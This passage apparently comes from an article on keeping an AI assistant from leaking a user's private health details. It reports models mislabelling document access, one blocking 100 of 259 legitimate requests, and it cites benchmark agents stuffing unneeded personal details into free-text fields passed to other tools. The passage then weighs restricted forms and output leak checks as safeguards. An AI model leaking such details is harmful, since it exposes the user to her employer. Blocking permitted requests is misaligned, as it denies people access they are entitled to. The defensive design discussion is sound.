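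The results got worse when models wrote the labels. Labels from Claude Sonnet 5 let through 64 requests that the human-written policy refused and blocked 34 that it allowed. Those from GPT-5.4 let through only 9 but blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate requests. Across five attempts with the same documents, labels from Claude Opus 4.8 let through between 34 and 57 forbidden requests. Nearly every model labeled a document's sensitivity more reliably than who should receive it. Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors could be reasonable disagreements.

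Maya has already decided who may know about her depression, so no model needs to write that part of the policy. But the model needs to know about her depression to plan her week, and Thornton and colleagues' program controls which documents reach the model, not what the model writes after receiving them.

One solution is to let the assistant that plans Maya's week know about her depression, but have another model write the email from a fixed form containing only the days she wants off, the medical appointment and the fact that she can't accept a pay cut. The form should have no box for notes, because the agents in *ToolPrivacyBench* often filled such boxes with details that the next tool didn't need. The email writer could then reveal the depression only by guessing it. But it also couldn't use background that Maya forgot to authorise, so the email might be less persuasive.

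Another solution is to check the finished email before sending it. This lets one model use all the information it has, but the check has the same weaknesses as any other test for leaks. If the result is unclear, the program can hold the email and show her the sentence that might reveal something. The assistant may also be able to reach her manager through the calendar, the leave form or messages to other agents, so the check has to cover those too to protect her.
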